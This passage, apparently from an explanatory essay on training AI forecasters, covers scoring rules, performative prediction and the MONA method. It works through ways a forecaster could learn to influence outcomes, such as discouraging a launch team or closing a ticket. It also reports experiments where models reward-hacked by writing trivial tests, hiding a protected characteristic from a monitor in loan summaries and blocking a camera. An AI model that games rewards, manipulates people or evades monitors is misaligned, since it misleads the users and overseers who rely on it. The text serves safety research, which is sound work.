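5. It calculates the negative Brier score for each answer to the remaining 320 or so questions, adds the rewards to the stored records and updates the model.

Han and colleagues trained three open models, with about 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters, this way for eight days. They ran the original and all eight daily versions of each model on the same 500 questions. Accuracy generally rose with each day of training, while the Brier score and the calibration error fell. All three models also improved on a separate benchmark that included multiple-choice and numerical questions, and they sometimes beat GPT-5.4 with web search. Han and colleagues plot these gains but do not state their size.

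Open questions largely solve the problem of leaked answers, because the web can't contain an outcome that doesn't exist yet. But doing well on them doesn't show that a model has learned to reason about events. Han and colleagues let their models read prediction markets and betting odds, so some of the improvement may come from finding and copying those numbers.

On open questions, FutureWorld meets one of the two conditions for an incentive to influence events, because the reward depends on what happens after the answer. The other condition is that the answer has some way to affect the event. The training cycle doesn't need anybody to read the forecasts, and Han and colleagues don't say whether they publish them. The model's only tool is a Google search, which can read pages but not change them. Its searches reach an outside company, but it is hard to see how they would affect the next day's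 events.

People who saw the forecasts could influence some of the events. For instance, one question in FutureWorld's benchmark is which words Google will say on its next earnings call, with "Banana" among the options, and an executive could settle that question by saying the word. One of the Polymarket questions in Turtel and colleagues (2025) was whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference that day. FutureWorld appears harmless because its model has no means of acting and its set-up doesn't require anyone to read the forecasts. The same scoring would be less safe if either of these changed.

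### Using market prices as the right answer

A model can also learn from open questions without waiting for them to resolve. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, used the current Polymarket price as the target. If the market puts an event at $m$ and the model answers $p$, the reward is

$$m\log p + (1-m)\log(1-p).$$

This is the expected logarithmic score if $m$ is the true chance, and it is highest when $p = m$. Levy used prices because single outcomes are noisy. A lucky answer can score higher than the best estimate on a single outcome, whereas with a price of 70 cents, a forecast of 70% always scores highest.

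To measure how much noise hurts training, Levy trained a small model on school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. When trained on the true answers, the model got about 75% of the problems right. Levy then treated each answer as the bias of a coin and rewarded the model based on the result of a single flip, and it got about 65% right. Rewarding only the format of the answer gave about 67.5%, so feedback from single flips usually did more harm than good.

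Levy trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on the 512 busiest markets. Their average rewards ended between −0.42 and −0.31, while the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −0.62 without this training. These rewards measure agreement with market prices, but they don't show how close the agreement is. Even a perfect copy of the prices would score below zero, because the markets are uncertain.

When Levy trained models on actual outcomes instead, they ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy acknowledges in a later note that these runs are weaker evidence against outcome rewards because the training divided rewards by their spread. The four systems in the table also show that training on outcomes can work despite the noise.

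Using the price removes the incentive to influence the event, because the price already exists when the model answers. Later events can't change the reward, even if the forecast is public and people act on it. Unlike answer-time evaluation, this method has no grader for the model to persuade.

However, the method cannot be used for the manager's launch, because no market trades on it. Where there is a market, the reward penalizes every departure from the price, including the well-founded ones that earned the simulated profit described above. This matters less while models are less accurate than markets. The best of the 12 models tested in *Forecast-Dojo* had a Brier score of 0.546, against 0.498 for the market.

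Prices can also leak. The models read short news summaries, and Levy found the exact price or one close to it in 8 of 1,024. The trainer must also record the price before anyone sees the forecast, because a forecast that traders have read could move the price, and the price is usually easier to move than the event.

### What would make a harmless set-up risky

None of the papers on these systems documents a trained forecaster influencing the outcome that determined its reward. Such influence is impossible with settled questions. It is possible in principle with FutureWorld, but Han and colleagues report no test for it. We can therefore infer little from the lack of documented cases about forecasters whose users act on their forecasts.

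Suppose the manager's company adapted FutureWorld to its own launches and posted the forecasts on a dashboard. The forecasts could affect a launch only if the people who determine its outcome read them and changed their plans in response. If the company also gave the model tools to message engineers or edit the project tracker, the model could affect a launch, or the record of it, without anybody reading its forecast.

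A longer horizon would leave more time for either kind of influence, but it isn't dangerous by itself. The questions in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* have horizons of 7 to 90 days, but they are already settled, so the model can't affect their outcomes. On an open question, 90 days would give the manager time to reorganise the project, and a model that updated its forecast weekly would have about a dozen chances to affect her decisions.

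Developers have reasons to move in this direction. Han and colleagues list operations planning among the possible uses of forecasters trained in FutureWorld, and people plan operations to change what happens. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues write that they are exploring feedback loops from deployed models, though they haven't evaluated them. Deploying a forecaster would supply a steady stream of new questions, but many of the training outcomes would come from people who had acted on its answers. It is less clear that training would reinforce this influence, because the usual update compares several answers to a question that has only one outcome.

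## Whether training would teach a forecaster to use its influence

In the launch example, a forecast of 0% has a better expected score than the honest 33%, because it discourages the team and makes a delay easier to predict. But a trained model won't necessarily answer 0%. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve the score. They call it *revealed* if a learner with enough capacity and experience would pick up that behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. Even a revealed incentive may have no effect, for instance because the behaviour is too hard to learn.

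The arithmetic of scoring rules shows that the forecaster has an incentive to use its influence, but whether training reveals that incentive to the forecaster depends on how the trainer turns scores into updates.

### Refitting, and trial and error

Suppose the company has many similar launches each quarter, and each has a chance of $0.2 + 0.4p$ of shipping on time after a forecast of $p$. One way to train a forecaster is to post a forecast, count how many products shipped on time, and use that frequency as the next forecast:

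$$p_{\text{next}} = 0.2 + 0.4p.$$

After a first forecast of 90%, 56% of the products ship on time. A forecast of 56% leads to 42.4% shipping on time, the next round gives 37.0%, and the forecasts approach 1/3. Each round removes 60% of the remaining gap. The procedure ends at the honest forecast even though another forecast would score better.

The company could instead try different forecasts on different batches of launches and keep the one that scores best. A forecast of $p$ has an average Brier score of $0.2 + 0.2p^2$, which is lowest at $p = 0$, so the company would end up forecasting 0.

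Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call the end point of refitting *performatively stable*, in contrast to the performatively optimal forecast that the search finds. For a single yes-or-no forecast under the Brier score, a stable forecast $p_S$ satisfies

$$p_S = \arg\min_p \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim f(p_S)}\,(p-y)^2,$$

and an optimal forecast $p_O$ satisfies

$$p_O = \arg\min_p \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim f(p)}\,(p-y)^2.$$

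The two definitions differ only in the argument of $f$. Alternative forecasts are scored on the outcomes that $p_S$ produces when testing for stability, but on the outcomes they would each produce when testing for optimality. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that under any strictly proper rule, a forecast is stable exactly when it is a fixed point. Here, 1/3 is stable and 0 is optimal.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. In one version, the forecast is $\tfrac12 + \theta$ and the real chance of heads is $\tfrac12 + 0.2 + 0.2\theta$. Refitting leads to a forecast of 75%, which is accurate. The best-scoring forecast is about 83%, although the real chance is then only about 77%.

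Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, the distance between the best-scoring report and the fixed point is at most $L/(1-L)$ times the distance between that report and 50%, where $L$ is the steepest slope of $f$ and is less than 1. In the launch example, $L$ is 0.4 and the best-scoring report is 0.5 away from 50%, so the bound is $0.4/0.6 \times 0.5 = 1/3$, which equals the actual distance.

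Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that its curvature never falls below some positive amount, and small changes in the model have only a limited effect on outcomes. If any of these conditions fails, refitting may never converge. In the Covid example from Boeken and co-authors, a forecast of 100% leads to social distancing and few cases, so the next forecast is 0%. Distancing then stops, cases rise, and the forecast returns to 100%.

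When there are several fixed points, the first forecast determines which one refitting reaches. In the bank-run example, a newspaper that started at 55% would end at 10%, and one that started at 65% would end at 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues see some safety in this, because refitting doesn't select among fixed points to serve any goal. Depositors would still face a likely run if the newspaper started at 65%.

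Real training adjusts a model in small steps instead of refitting it completely. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, gradient descent also leads to fixed points if each step treats the latest outcome frequencies as given. Learning from one outcome at a time is harder, and *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) notes that fast convergence to a stable point isn't obviously possible there.

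Different *no-regret learning* methods may lead to different results. The term covers any method whose average shortfall against the best fixed alternative vanishes over time. Oesterheld and colleagues measure the shortfall on the outcomes that actually occurred, and the forecasts become accurate. They contrast this with 2022 work by Jagadeesan and others, in which no-regret methods converge to the performative optimum.

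Trial and error would also need many launches to find the dishonest forecast. Forecasts of 0% and 33% differ by only 0.022 in expected score, while individual scores vary widely with the outcome. The company would need about 1,400 launches with each forecast for the expected difference to reach the usual 5% significance threshold. But training can respond to differences that aren't statistically significant, and small gains from many kinds of question could together reinforce a general habit of pessimism.

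### Several answers, one outcome

The group-relative updates common in forecaster training compare several answers to the same question. A launch happens only once, so all the answers are scored against the same outcome. Reinforcement learning with these updates may therefore not end at 0, even though one might expect that from trial and error. The argument below is inferred from the arithmetic of the update, not from experiments.

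Suppose the model draws $n$ answers $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and the manager sees only one of them, $p_s$. The launch then has a chance $q = f(p_s)$. Each answer's reward is its negative Brier score, and its *advantage* $A_i$ is its reward minus the group's average. For a given group of answers, the expected advantage is

$$\mathbb{E}[A_i] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}(p_j - q)^2 - (p_i - q)^2.$$

The uncertainty term $q(1-q)$ is part of every answer's expected score, so it drops out when the trainer subtracts the average. That term made it worthwhile to discourage the team. Under the remaining terms, the answer closest to the real chance scores best.

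The table compares two sampled answers, 0% and 33%. A lower expected score is better.

| Who sees what | Expected score of 0% | Expected score of 33% | Answer that training reinforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| One launch, and the manager sees 33% | 0.333 | 0.222 | 33% |
| One launch, and the manager sees 0% | 0.200 | 0.178 | 33% |
| Two launches, each team sees one answer | 0.200 | 0.222 | 0% |

In the second row, the manager has read the discouraging forecast and the chance of shipping has fallen to 20%. The 33% answer still scores better, because it is closer to 20% than 0% is. The discouragement helps both answers, so it gives neither an advantage over the other.

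Suppose the model's answers cluster around $m$. The displayed answer is then close to $m$, the real chance is close to $f(m)$, and the update moves the cluster towards $f(m)$. The cluster stops moving when $m = f(m)$, which happens at 1/3. A cluster near 0 would move up, because answers slightly above 0 would be closer to the real chance of 20%. On this argument, group-relative training with a shared outcome behaves like refitting.

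In the third row, each answer goes to different users and has its own outcome. A trainer might test each answer on a separate simulated manager, or send the answers to different teams with similar launches. The answers then have different uncertainty terms, which no longer cancel, and training favours 0%.

The incentive also returns if the model gives one answer per launch and the trainer compares its reward with the average over other launches. This is a natural way to train a deployed forecaster, since each manager normally receives one answer. The trainer could restore the shared outcome by drawing three more answers that nobody sees and scoring all four against the same launch.

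The argument also assumes that the answers are spread narrowly and fairly evenly around their centre. If the spread is broad or lopsided, the link between the displayed answer and the outcome can shift the resting point.

The forecast must also be the model's only means of influence. Suppose one of four attempts closes a ticket in the project tracker, lowering the chance of shipping to 5%. It then forecasts 5%, while the other three forecast 33%. All four face the same outcome, but only the first forecast takes the closed ticket into account. Its expected score is 0.048, against 0.128 for the others (lower is better), so training would reinforce closing the ticket and forecasting failure.

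Finally, the trainer must not divide the advantages by the spread of rewards in the group. That division makes forecasts overconfident on settled questions too, so forecasts for a launch with a real chance of 1/3 would drift down even if nobody could influence it. An auditor who saw forecasts fall below the honest value would therefore have to check whether they also fell on questions nobody could affect.

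Han and colleagues train FutureWorld's models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and all four attempts at a question share one outcome. If people began to read the forecasts, the shared outcome would remove most of the incentive to influence events through their numbers alone. But the usual form of GRPO divides by the spread of rewards, so the forecasts may not settle at the honest value. According to Han and colleagues, another live system, UniPat AI's Echo, rewards its forecaster using rubrics instead of outcomes. The comparison therefore doesn't apply there.

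### When developers select among whole models

Besides updating a single model, developers shape a forecaster by training several versions and keeping the ones that score best. Krueger and colleagues built two small tests to see whether this selection brings out a hidden incentive. In both, a behaviour gives the learner worse results now and better results later, and a learner passes if it ignores the later benefit.

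In the first test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round and therefore perfectly predictable.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma against the learner's own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current round's reward by half a point and raises the next round's by a full point. Constant cooperation earns 0 per round and constant defection earns −0.5. A learner trained only on each round's immediate reward should still always defect.

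Krueger and colleagues found that learners trained by ordinary methods passed both tests, almost never picking up the behaviour that lowered their immediate score. The first test used stochastic gradient descent, and the second used REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and at intervals replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed, and shorter intervals between replacements made failure more common.

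The learners failed even when replacement followed every step and depended only on that step's reward, so the failure does not require evaluating them over a longer period. A learner that usually cooperates probably cooperated in the previous round too, so its current reward tends to be high. Selection on current reward alone can therefore favor such learners.

Krueger and colleagues tested the two explanations separately. When they replaced population-based training with an outer layer of REINFORCE that summed rewards over an interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, could fail even without an outer layer. In three of five runs it cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time, although it gave future rewards no weight. Its current and previous moves were usually the same, which inflated its estimate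 of the value of cooperating.

They also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article increased users' interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw used the service less. Across 20 runs, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. Some of this change was built into the simulation and also occurred under ordinary training. Among learners of equal accuracy, population-based training caused more change only when accuracy was above 60%.

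Their remedy, *context swapping*, rotates the learners through copies of the environment, so the benefit of one learner's sacrifice goes to the next learner to arrive. This brought cooperation close to the level of ordinary training in most settings. Ten learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time with replacement after every step. Context swapping didn't work well in the recommender.

The safety researcher Evan Hubinger has since published code for replicating parts of the prisoner's dilemma test. The policy in that test has a single adjustable parameter, and Krueger and colleagues kept both tests simple so that a learner would act on any revealed incentive. The tests therefore show that the choice of training procedure can matter even when the reward stays the same, but they don't show how often it would matter with a language model.

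The same kind of selection could occur with launch forecasts. Suppose the company runs two versions of its forecaster, one that always reports 0% and one that honestly reports 33%. If they serve different teams, the 0% version gets the better score, 0.200 against 0.222, so the company keeps it. If both versions forecast the same launches, the 33% version scores better whichever forecast the managers see. Han and colleagues compared their daily versions of each model on the same 500 questions, which avoids this problem.

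Customers could also select for forecasters that influence outcomes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists economic competition and population-based training among the pressures that could produce manipulative forecasters without any gradient that rewards influence. Managers who chose a provider by its published Brier score would favour one whose forecasts had made its customers' projects predictable.

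### What a model learns from settled questions alone

Most outcome-trained forecasters have been trained only on settled questions, where their answers could not affect the result. Rubi and Johannes argue in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that such training doesn't determine whether a forecaster will consider its influence. They call a forecaster *consequence-blind* if it ignores the effects of its answer when choosing it, and *consequence-aware* if it takes them into account. On historical data, the two can give identical answers and receive identical rewards, but they may answer differently once people start acting on the forecasts.

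Suppose half of the company's past launches shipped on time, before anybody posted forecasts. Three models could all learn to answer 50% on those launches and then behave differently on a dashboard:

| What the model does | Forecast it posts | Resulting chance of shipping |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the effect of its forecast | 50% | 40% |
| Allows for the effect and reports honestly | 33% | 33% |
| Allows for the effect and maximises its score | 0% | 20% |

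Rubi and Johannes describe a similar ambiguity. A model might aim to be as accurate as it can at answer time, or it might aim for its forecast to turn out accurate at resolution. A model with the second aim would help its forecast come true if it could. It can't do this on questions that are already settled, so the two models perform equally well in training.

They also give a reason to expect honest behaviour. A model that reports its estimate and a model that maximises its score must both work out how likely the event is, but the second must also calculate which report would score best. Under a proper scoring rule, the best report on a settled question is the estimate itself, so training doesn't reward the extra calculation, and the simpler rule of reporting the estimate has an advantage.

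This reply is somewhat persuasive, particularly for a model that learns forecasting from scratch. It is weaker for a language model that can already plan and has probably read about bank runs and self-fulfilling prophecies, because such a model may need little more training to learn the extra calculation. Simplicity also doesn't favour the honest forecast of 33% over 50%, since ignoring the forecast's effect is simpler still. Rubi and Johannes themselves think complete blindness to consequences is unlikely to arise by default, and they don't know how to make training favour it.

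A developer could test what a model has learned by telling it how the team reacts to each forecast and asking for the number the team will see. Answers near 50%, 33% and 0% would point to the three behaviours in the table. The test would miss a model that answers differently when it detects a test.

Hudson's experiments instead build influence into the training. In a toy environment with eight possible actions and eight outcomes, models predicted the result of each action, and a simulated decision-maker used these predictions to choose one. Hudson let the gradient run through the effect of the predictions on that choice. The models became more accurate about the actions chosen, because they steered the decision-maker towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all actions fell, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving.

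Pretraining the models on historical data made no major difference to these findings, which suggests that starting with a harmless model gives little protection if later training rewards influence. Hudson also tried to undo the manipulation by removing the part of the gradient that ran through the decision, which amounts to training on historical data again. The manipulation decreased, but more slowly and by less than under a zero-sum scoring scheme that used two different predictions from the same model. Because Hudson deliberately included influence in the gradient, the experiment can't show whether a model trained only on settled questions would start manipulating.

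Retraining on outcomes from real use would at least correct a model that ignores its own effect. In the launch example, refitting would take its forecast from 50% to 40%, then 36%, then 34%. But the correction holds only for people who react as the training users did. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study this problem for models that retrain on a sample of users before a wider release. In the worst case, people in the sample react in ways that make the predictions true, while the wider population reacts in ways that make them false. Their limits on the resulting error depend partly on the sample's size and the share of it that changed its behaviour in response to the predictions.

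Suppose the company refits its forecaster on pilot teams that lose heart after a low forecast, and its forecast settles at 33%, which is accurate for those teams. The company then releases it to managers who respond to a low forecast by adding engineers, so that a forecast of $p$ leads to a $0.8 - 0.4p$ chance of shipping on time. A forecast of 33% now leads to a 67% chance.

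## What myopic training removes and what it leaves

Repeatedly refitting a forecaster on outcomes leads it towards an honest report, but other ways of training on the same outcomes can reward it for using its influence. One proposed safeguard is *myopic training*, which reinforces an action only by its immediate reward, not by rewards later in the episode.

Take the manager who asks for a new forecast every Monday until 1 June. Ordinary reinforcement learning can treat her thirteen questions as one episode. It then favours the action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ that maximises

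$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right].$$

The first term is the reward for this Monday's answer. The sum adds the expected rewards for later Mondays, up to the last one, $T$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much those later rewards count. Myopic training sets $\gamma$ to 0, so only $r(s_i,a_i)$ remains.

Suppose only the first Monday's forecast affects the team, the chance of shipping is again $0.2 + 0.4p$, and the model answers honestly on the other twelve Mondays. Opening with 0% instead of 33% improves the first expected Brier score by 0.022. It also improves each later score by 0.062, because a 20% chance is easier to forecast than a 33% chance. Without discounting, ordinary training credits the first answer with the total improvement of 0.769, while myopic training credits it with only 0.022.

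### Why a short horizon doesn't help a single forecast

The remaining 0.022 is the gain from the original launch example, in which the model answered only once. That episode contains one action and one reward, so myopic training has no later rewards to ignore, and its objective is the same as the ordinary one. If the trainer computes the reward on 1 June, the manager's reaction has already affected it, and a report of 0% still has the best expected score.

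"Immediate" refers to the order of steps in the episode, not to calendar time. A reward that arrives three months after an answer is still immediate if the model takes no other action in between. To separate a forecast from its consequences, the trainer therefore has to restrict what the reward may depend on rather than shorten the horizon.

Myopic training scores a model only one step ahead, but the model may still plan much further and have goals that extend beyond the present. Developers train language models to predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, yet the models learn to write coherent paragraphs. Similarly, if an expert rewards an adviser each Monday for advice that should help a launch in June, the adviser has to think about June to predict what the expert will like.

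### From approval-directed agents to MONA

A purely myopic adviser would learn little about long projects. If the only reward comes when a project launches on 1 June, myopic training gives no credit for good advice in March. The trainer needs to reward that advice in March, based on its likely effects by June.

Paul Christiano suggested a source for such a reward in his 2014 work on *approval-directed agents*. An approval-directed agent takes the action that a human overseer would rate most highly after considering it at length. A goal-directed chess program plays the move most likely to win, whereas an approval-directed one plays the move its overseer thinks is best. It misses good moves that the overseer doesn't appreciate, but it gains nothing from consequences that the overseer can't foresee.

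Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, credit Christiano with a similar aim and turn it into a training method. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In a post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah explain that they want to prevent bad behaviour even when nobody can tell that it is happening. The method works as follows:

1. The trainer divides each episode into single steps, so that later rewards don't flow back to earlier actions.
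2. At each step, an overseer estimates how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. This estimate is the approval, $r^A$.
3. The trainer adds the approval to the ordinary reward for that step, $r^I$.
4. Training favours the action with the highest sum, $r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$.

The approval must not depend on observing what the action led to, though the overseer can think as much as she likes about what it might lead to. The approval can come from human ratings, a reward model or another AI system, and an overseer can even commission a research project before giving it.

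This rule restricts only $r^A$, while $r^I$ is the reward that the task already provides. If the trainer uses the June Brier score as $r^I$ for a single forecast, the model can still gain by discouraging the team, however carefully the overseer forms her approval. For a forecaster, the rule therefore needs to cover the whole reward, including $r^I$.

### What the theorem covers

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about which variables an agent can benefit from controlling. In their diagram, arrows run from each cause to its effects. The agent has a *control incentive* over a variable if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that variable, to a reward that counts in its objective.

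Under ordinary training, the first Monday's answer affects the next situation, and through it every later situation and its reward. All those rewards count, so the agent has a control incentive over all these situations and rewards. Under MONA, the only rewards that count for this answer are its own $r^I$ and $r^A$. The agent has a control incentive over those two rewards and the next situation, but not over later situations or rewards.

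The theorem therefore rules out control incentives only over what comes after the current step. In the one-answer launch example, the manager's reaction and the launch both lie between the answer and the June score, so the agent has a control incentive over both. If a grader fixes the reward before the manager reacts, the path from answer to reward no longer runs through the launch, but it still runs through the grader. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives approval.

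They also stress that removing an incentive doesn't guarantee good behaviour. An action that earns high approval now might happen to begin a harmful strategy, which the agent could then continue one step at a time. They consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for such strategies, because long strategies that look good but do harm are hard to find by accident.

### Three experiments with the same rewards

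Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on *multi-step reward hacking*, in which several actions together earn a high reward for something the designer didn't want. In each comparison, ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards, but only ordinary training let rewards from later steps reinforce earlier actions.

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The reward for the code depended on the share of those ten tests it passed, with a small penalty for length. The researchers trained Gemini on 649 problems and told it to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at such problems for training to improve it.

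With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests. After about 500 training steps, it typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it used a list already in order, and its solution returned the list unchanged. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on tests it hadn't written. The MONA model earned a lower measured reward but did better on those tests. Both patterns held across ten runs of each method.

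The second experiment used simulated loan applications. A model summarised each application, then used only that summary to decide whether to accept it. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned a personal characteristic the decision was supposed to ignore. The researchers built the data so that using this characteristic would improve the score.

The ordinarily trained model scored higher than was possible without using the characteristic, yet the monitor penalised almost nothing. When the researchers changed only that characteristic in the applications, the model's score fell sharply. The MONA model reached roughly the best score possible without the characteristic, and the same change barely affected its score. The monitor may have contributed little. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, and the ordinary model still hid the information in its summaries.

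The third experiment used a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned a point for each box it pushed into the hole. The designers wanted it to push in only one, and the episode ended when the camera saw a box go in. But the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. Agents with long horizons learned to do this, while the MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped.

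In the grid, the researchers calculated MONA's approval from how well each action served the intended behaviour, then added random errors to it. With large errors, the fully myopic agent did worse, but agents with some intermediate horizons still performed well without blocking the camera. In another test, the researchers started with a neural network that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained it to stop, so MONA can remove the habit as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

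These experiments give good evidence that the horizon matters when an early action can make a later reward easier to earn. A forecaster that answers every Monday could have a similar incentive, but none of the experiments tested a forecaster. A fourth experiment, with agents bidding in auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary training didn't produce the expected collusion.

MONA also doesn't prevent *single-step reward hacking*, in which one action earns a high reward that it doesn't deserve. In the programming experiment, for example, the model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. For a forecaster that answers only once, every reward hack takes a single step, so it gains nothing from MONA's short horizon, but it can benefit from the rule about observed consequences.

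### Approval from a learned overseer

In the grid, the approval came from a calculation that already contained the right behaviour. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, asked what happens when the overseer has to learn that behaviour. He first confirmed the original contrast using released data from a neural-network version. The ordinarily trained agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and did the intended task in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never blocked the camera and did the intended task in 99.9%.

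Heath then trained one classifier to estimate the probability of the intended behaviour and another to estimate the probability of reward hacking. He used the difference between the two estimates as approval. His best agent with learned approval never blocked the camera either, but it did the intended task in only 11.9% of cases.

This result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack its reward. He trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most configurations only once. Longer training might have improved the agent or brought back the camera-blocking.

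### When approval came from running a frozen model

An overseer could try to improve her approval by simulating what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on the loan task by having a *frozen* model, one that training doesn't change, make the loan decision from each summary. They used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary.

A separate, frozen model made the decision, so the model that wrote the summaries couldn't coordinate with a later decision of its own. It learned to influence the frozen model instead. The unwanted behaviour returned even though the optimisation was still myopic. The summaries carried hidden information about the characteristic, and the decisions depended on it.

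Someone training a forecaster could make the same mistake by showing each forecast to a simulated manager, simulating the launch, and rewarding the model on 1 March according to the resulting Brier score. The model would receive its reward before the real manager had read anything. But if the simulated team reacts like the real one, a report of 0% again has the best expected score.

Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of forming approval by how much they depend on outcomes. They expect methods that depend more on outcomes to produce higher measured reward but be less safe. The table lists the methods from safest to least safe, using the example of an adviser that recommends dropping the payments feature.

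| How the manager forms her approval | Bad advice that could still earn approval |
|---|---|
| She predicts how she would finish the project herself after taking the advice | Advice that wrongly seems to help her own plan |
| She predicts how useful the advice will be if the model continues to advise her | Advice that wrongly seems useful to her |
| She asks a prediction market or a research team | Advice that the experts expect to score well for reasons she would reject |
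| She follows the advice in a simulation | Advice that nudges her into harmful steps without her noticing |
| The model carries on by itself in the simulation | Nearly anything that ordinary training would reward, if the simulation is realistic |
| She waits for the real outcome | Anything that ordinary training would reward |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to often be the right one, and they used that kind of approval in their main experiments. They support their ranking with a conceptual argument, and the frozen-model test is evidence for one part of it. They leave it to others to measure how safety and performance change along the whole range.

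### Why a perfect grader would still prefer 0%

MONA's rule allows approval based on predicted consequences but not on observed ones. If the predictions are good enough, the incentive to influence the outcome returns.

A grader might read the launch forecast on 1 March and estimate the Brier score it will receive. If she knows exactly how the team will react to it, she will expect a report of 0% to score better than the honest 33%, so she will prefer it. She has not seen any consequences, and the launch can't change the grade she gives, but she still rewards discouraging the team exactly as the June score would.

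Suppose the approval for each action equals the future reward that would follow if the agent then acted as well as possible. In *MONA*, Farquhar and colleagues prove that their method then finds a policy that is optimal for the original, long-horizon reward. They present this as evidence that short-sighted training can solve any task if the approval is good enough. But perfect approval will also reinforce any unwanted behaviour that the original reward reinforces.

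The prediction market in their ranking has the same weakness. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden information in a summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve of the summary without knowing why it would score well. If the manager asked a market to predict the forecaster's Brier score, traders who understood her team would bet on a good score for a discouraging forecast.

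A less knowledgeable grader could do better here. Suppose she thinks the chance of shipping is 50% whatever the model reports. She would predict a Brier score of $(p-0.5)^2 + 0.25$ and prefer an answer of 50%. She would be wrong about the launch, because the chance of shipping is 40% after a forecast of 50%, but she wouldn't reward pessimism. If she then learned how the team reacts to forecasts and kept predicting the Brier score, she would start to reward pessimism.

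So the grader needs to judge accuracy without giving credit for influence, and her instructions determine whether she does. In the table, the grader knows exactly how the team will react. As before, the chance of shipping would be 50% if nobody saw a forecast.

| What the grader estimates | Forecast with the best grade | Chance of shipping after that forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The Brier score that the forecast will receive | 0% | 20% |
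| The gap between the forecast and the chance after the team reads it | 33% | 33% |
| The gap between the forecast and the chance if nobody reads it | 50% | 40% |

The second grader leaves out the uncertainty of the launch, so making the outcome predictable doesn't raise the grade. This grade is best for a manager who wants a number she can plan around. But it doesn't help choose between fixed points, since all three in the bank-run example would receive a perfect grade.

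The third grader compares the forecast with something the forecast can't change, so she gives no credit for influence, even when it makes the forecast come true. But the number she rewards becomes inaccurate once the team acts on it, so the manager would have to treat it as a description of the project as it stood before anyone reacted.

Both graders need to know things that real graders can only estimate. The second has to know how the team will respond to each possible forecast, and the third has to know the chance of a launch that nobody had forecast. A grader who marks the evidence and reasoning against a rubric doesn't have to estimate that chance, but she does have to know what good reasoning looks like.

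### The cost of rewarding only what an overseer can foresee

The obvious objection to MONA is that an overseer won't approve of good plans she doesn't understand, and Farquhar and colleagues accept this. Their example is the 37th move in the second game of the 2016 match in which the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move looked like a mistake and saw only later that it was brilliant. An overseer would probably have marked it down, so a model trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it.

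A model trained with MONA can do more than copy its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for an action is the future reward an expert would earn by taking over afterwards, the resulting policy earns at least as much reward as the expert's own. At every step, the model can choose a better action than the expert would have chosen, provided the expert can recognise its value.

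A developer can also allow a horizon of several steps. In the grid, longer horizons generally improved performance, but beyond a certain length the agent learned to block the camera. The safe horizon was longer when blocking the camera took several boxes, because the agent then needed more steps to do it. In practice nobody would know how many steps the shortest harmful strategy takes, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend a cautious estimate.

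They don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking in those systems, and that monitoring was the better first response. They recommend MONA for more capable systems, or for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

How much a forecaster loses when it is evaluated at answer time depends on whether its best insights look convincing then. Suppose the model has learned that launches slip when the team stops arguing in the project tracker. A grader who hasn't noticed this pattern might mark the forecast down, while an outcome reward on last year's launches would reinforce it. A forecaster can therefore learn patterns from resolved questions that its overseers don't know, so it needs an overseer with exceptional foresight less than an agent does.

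### Ngo's arguments against myopic training

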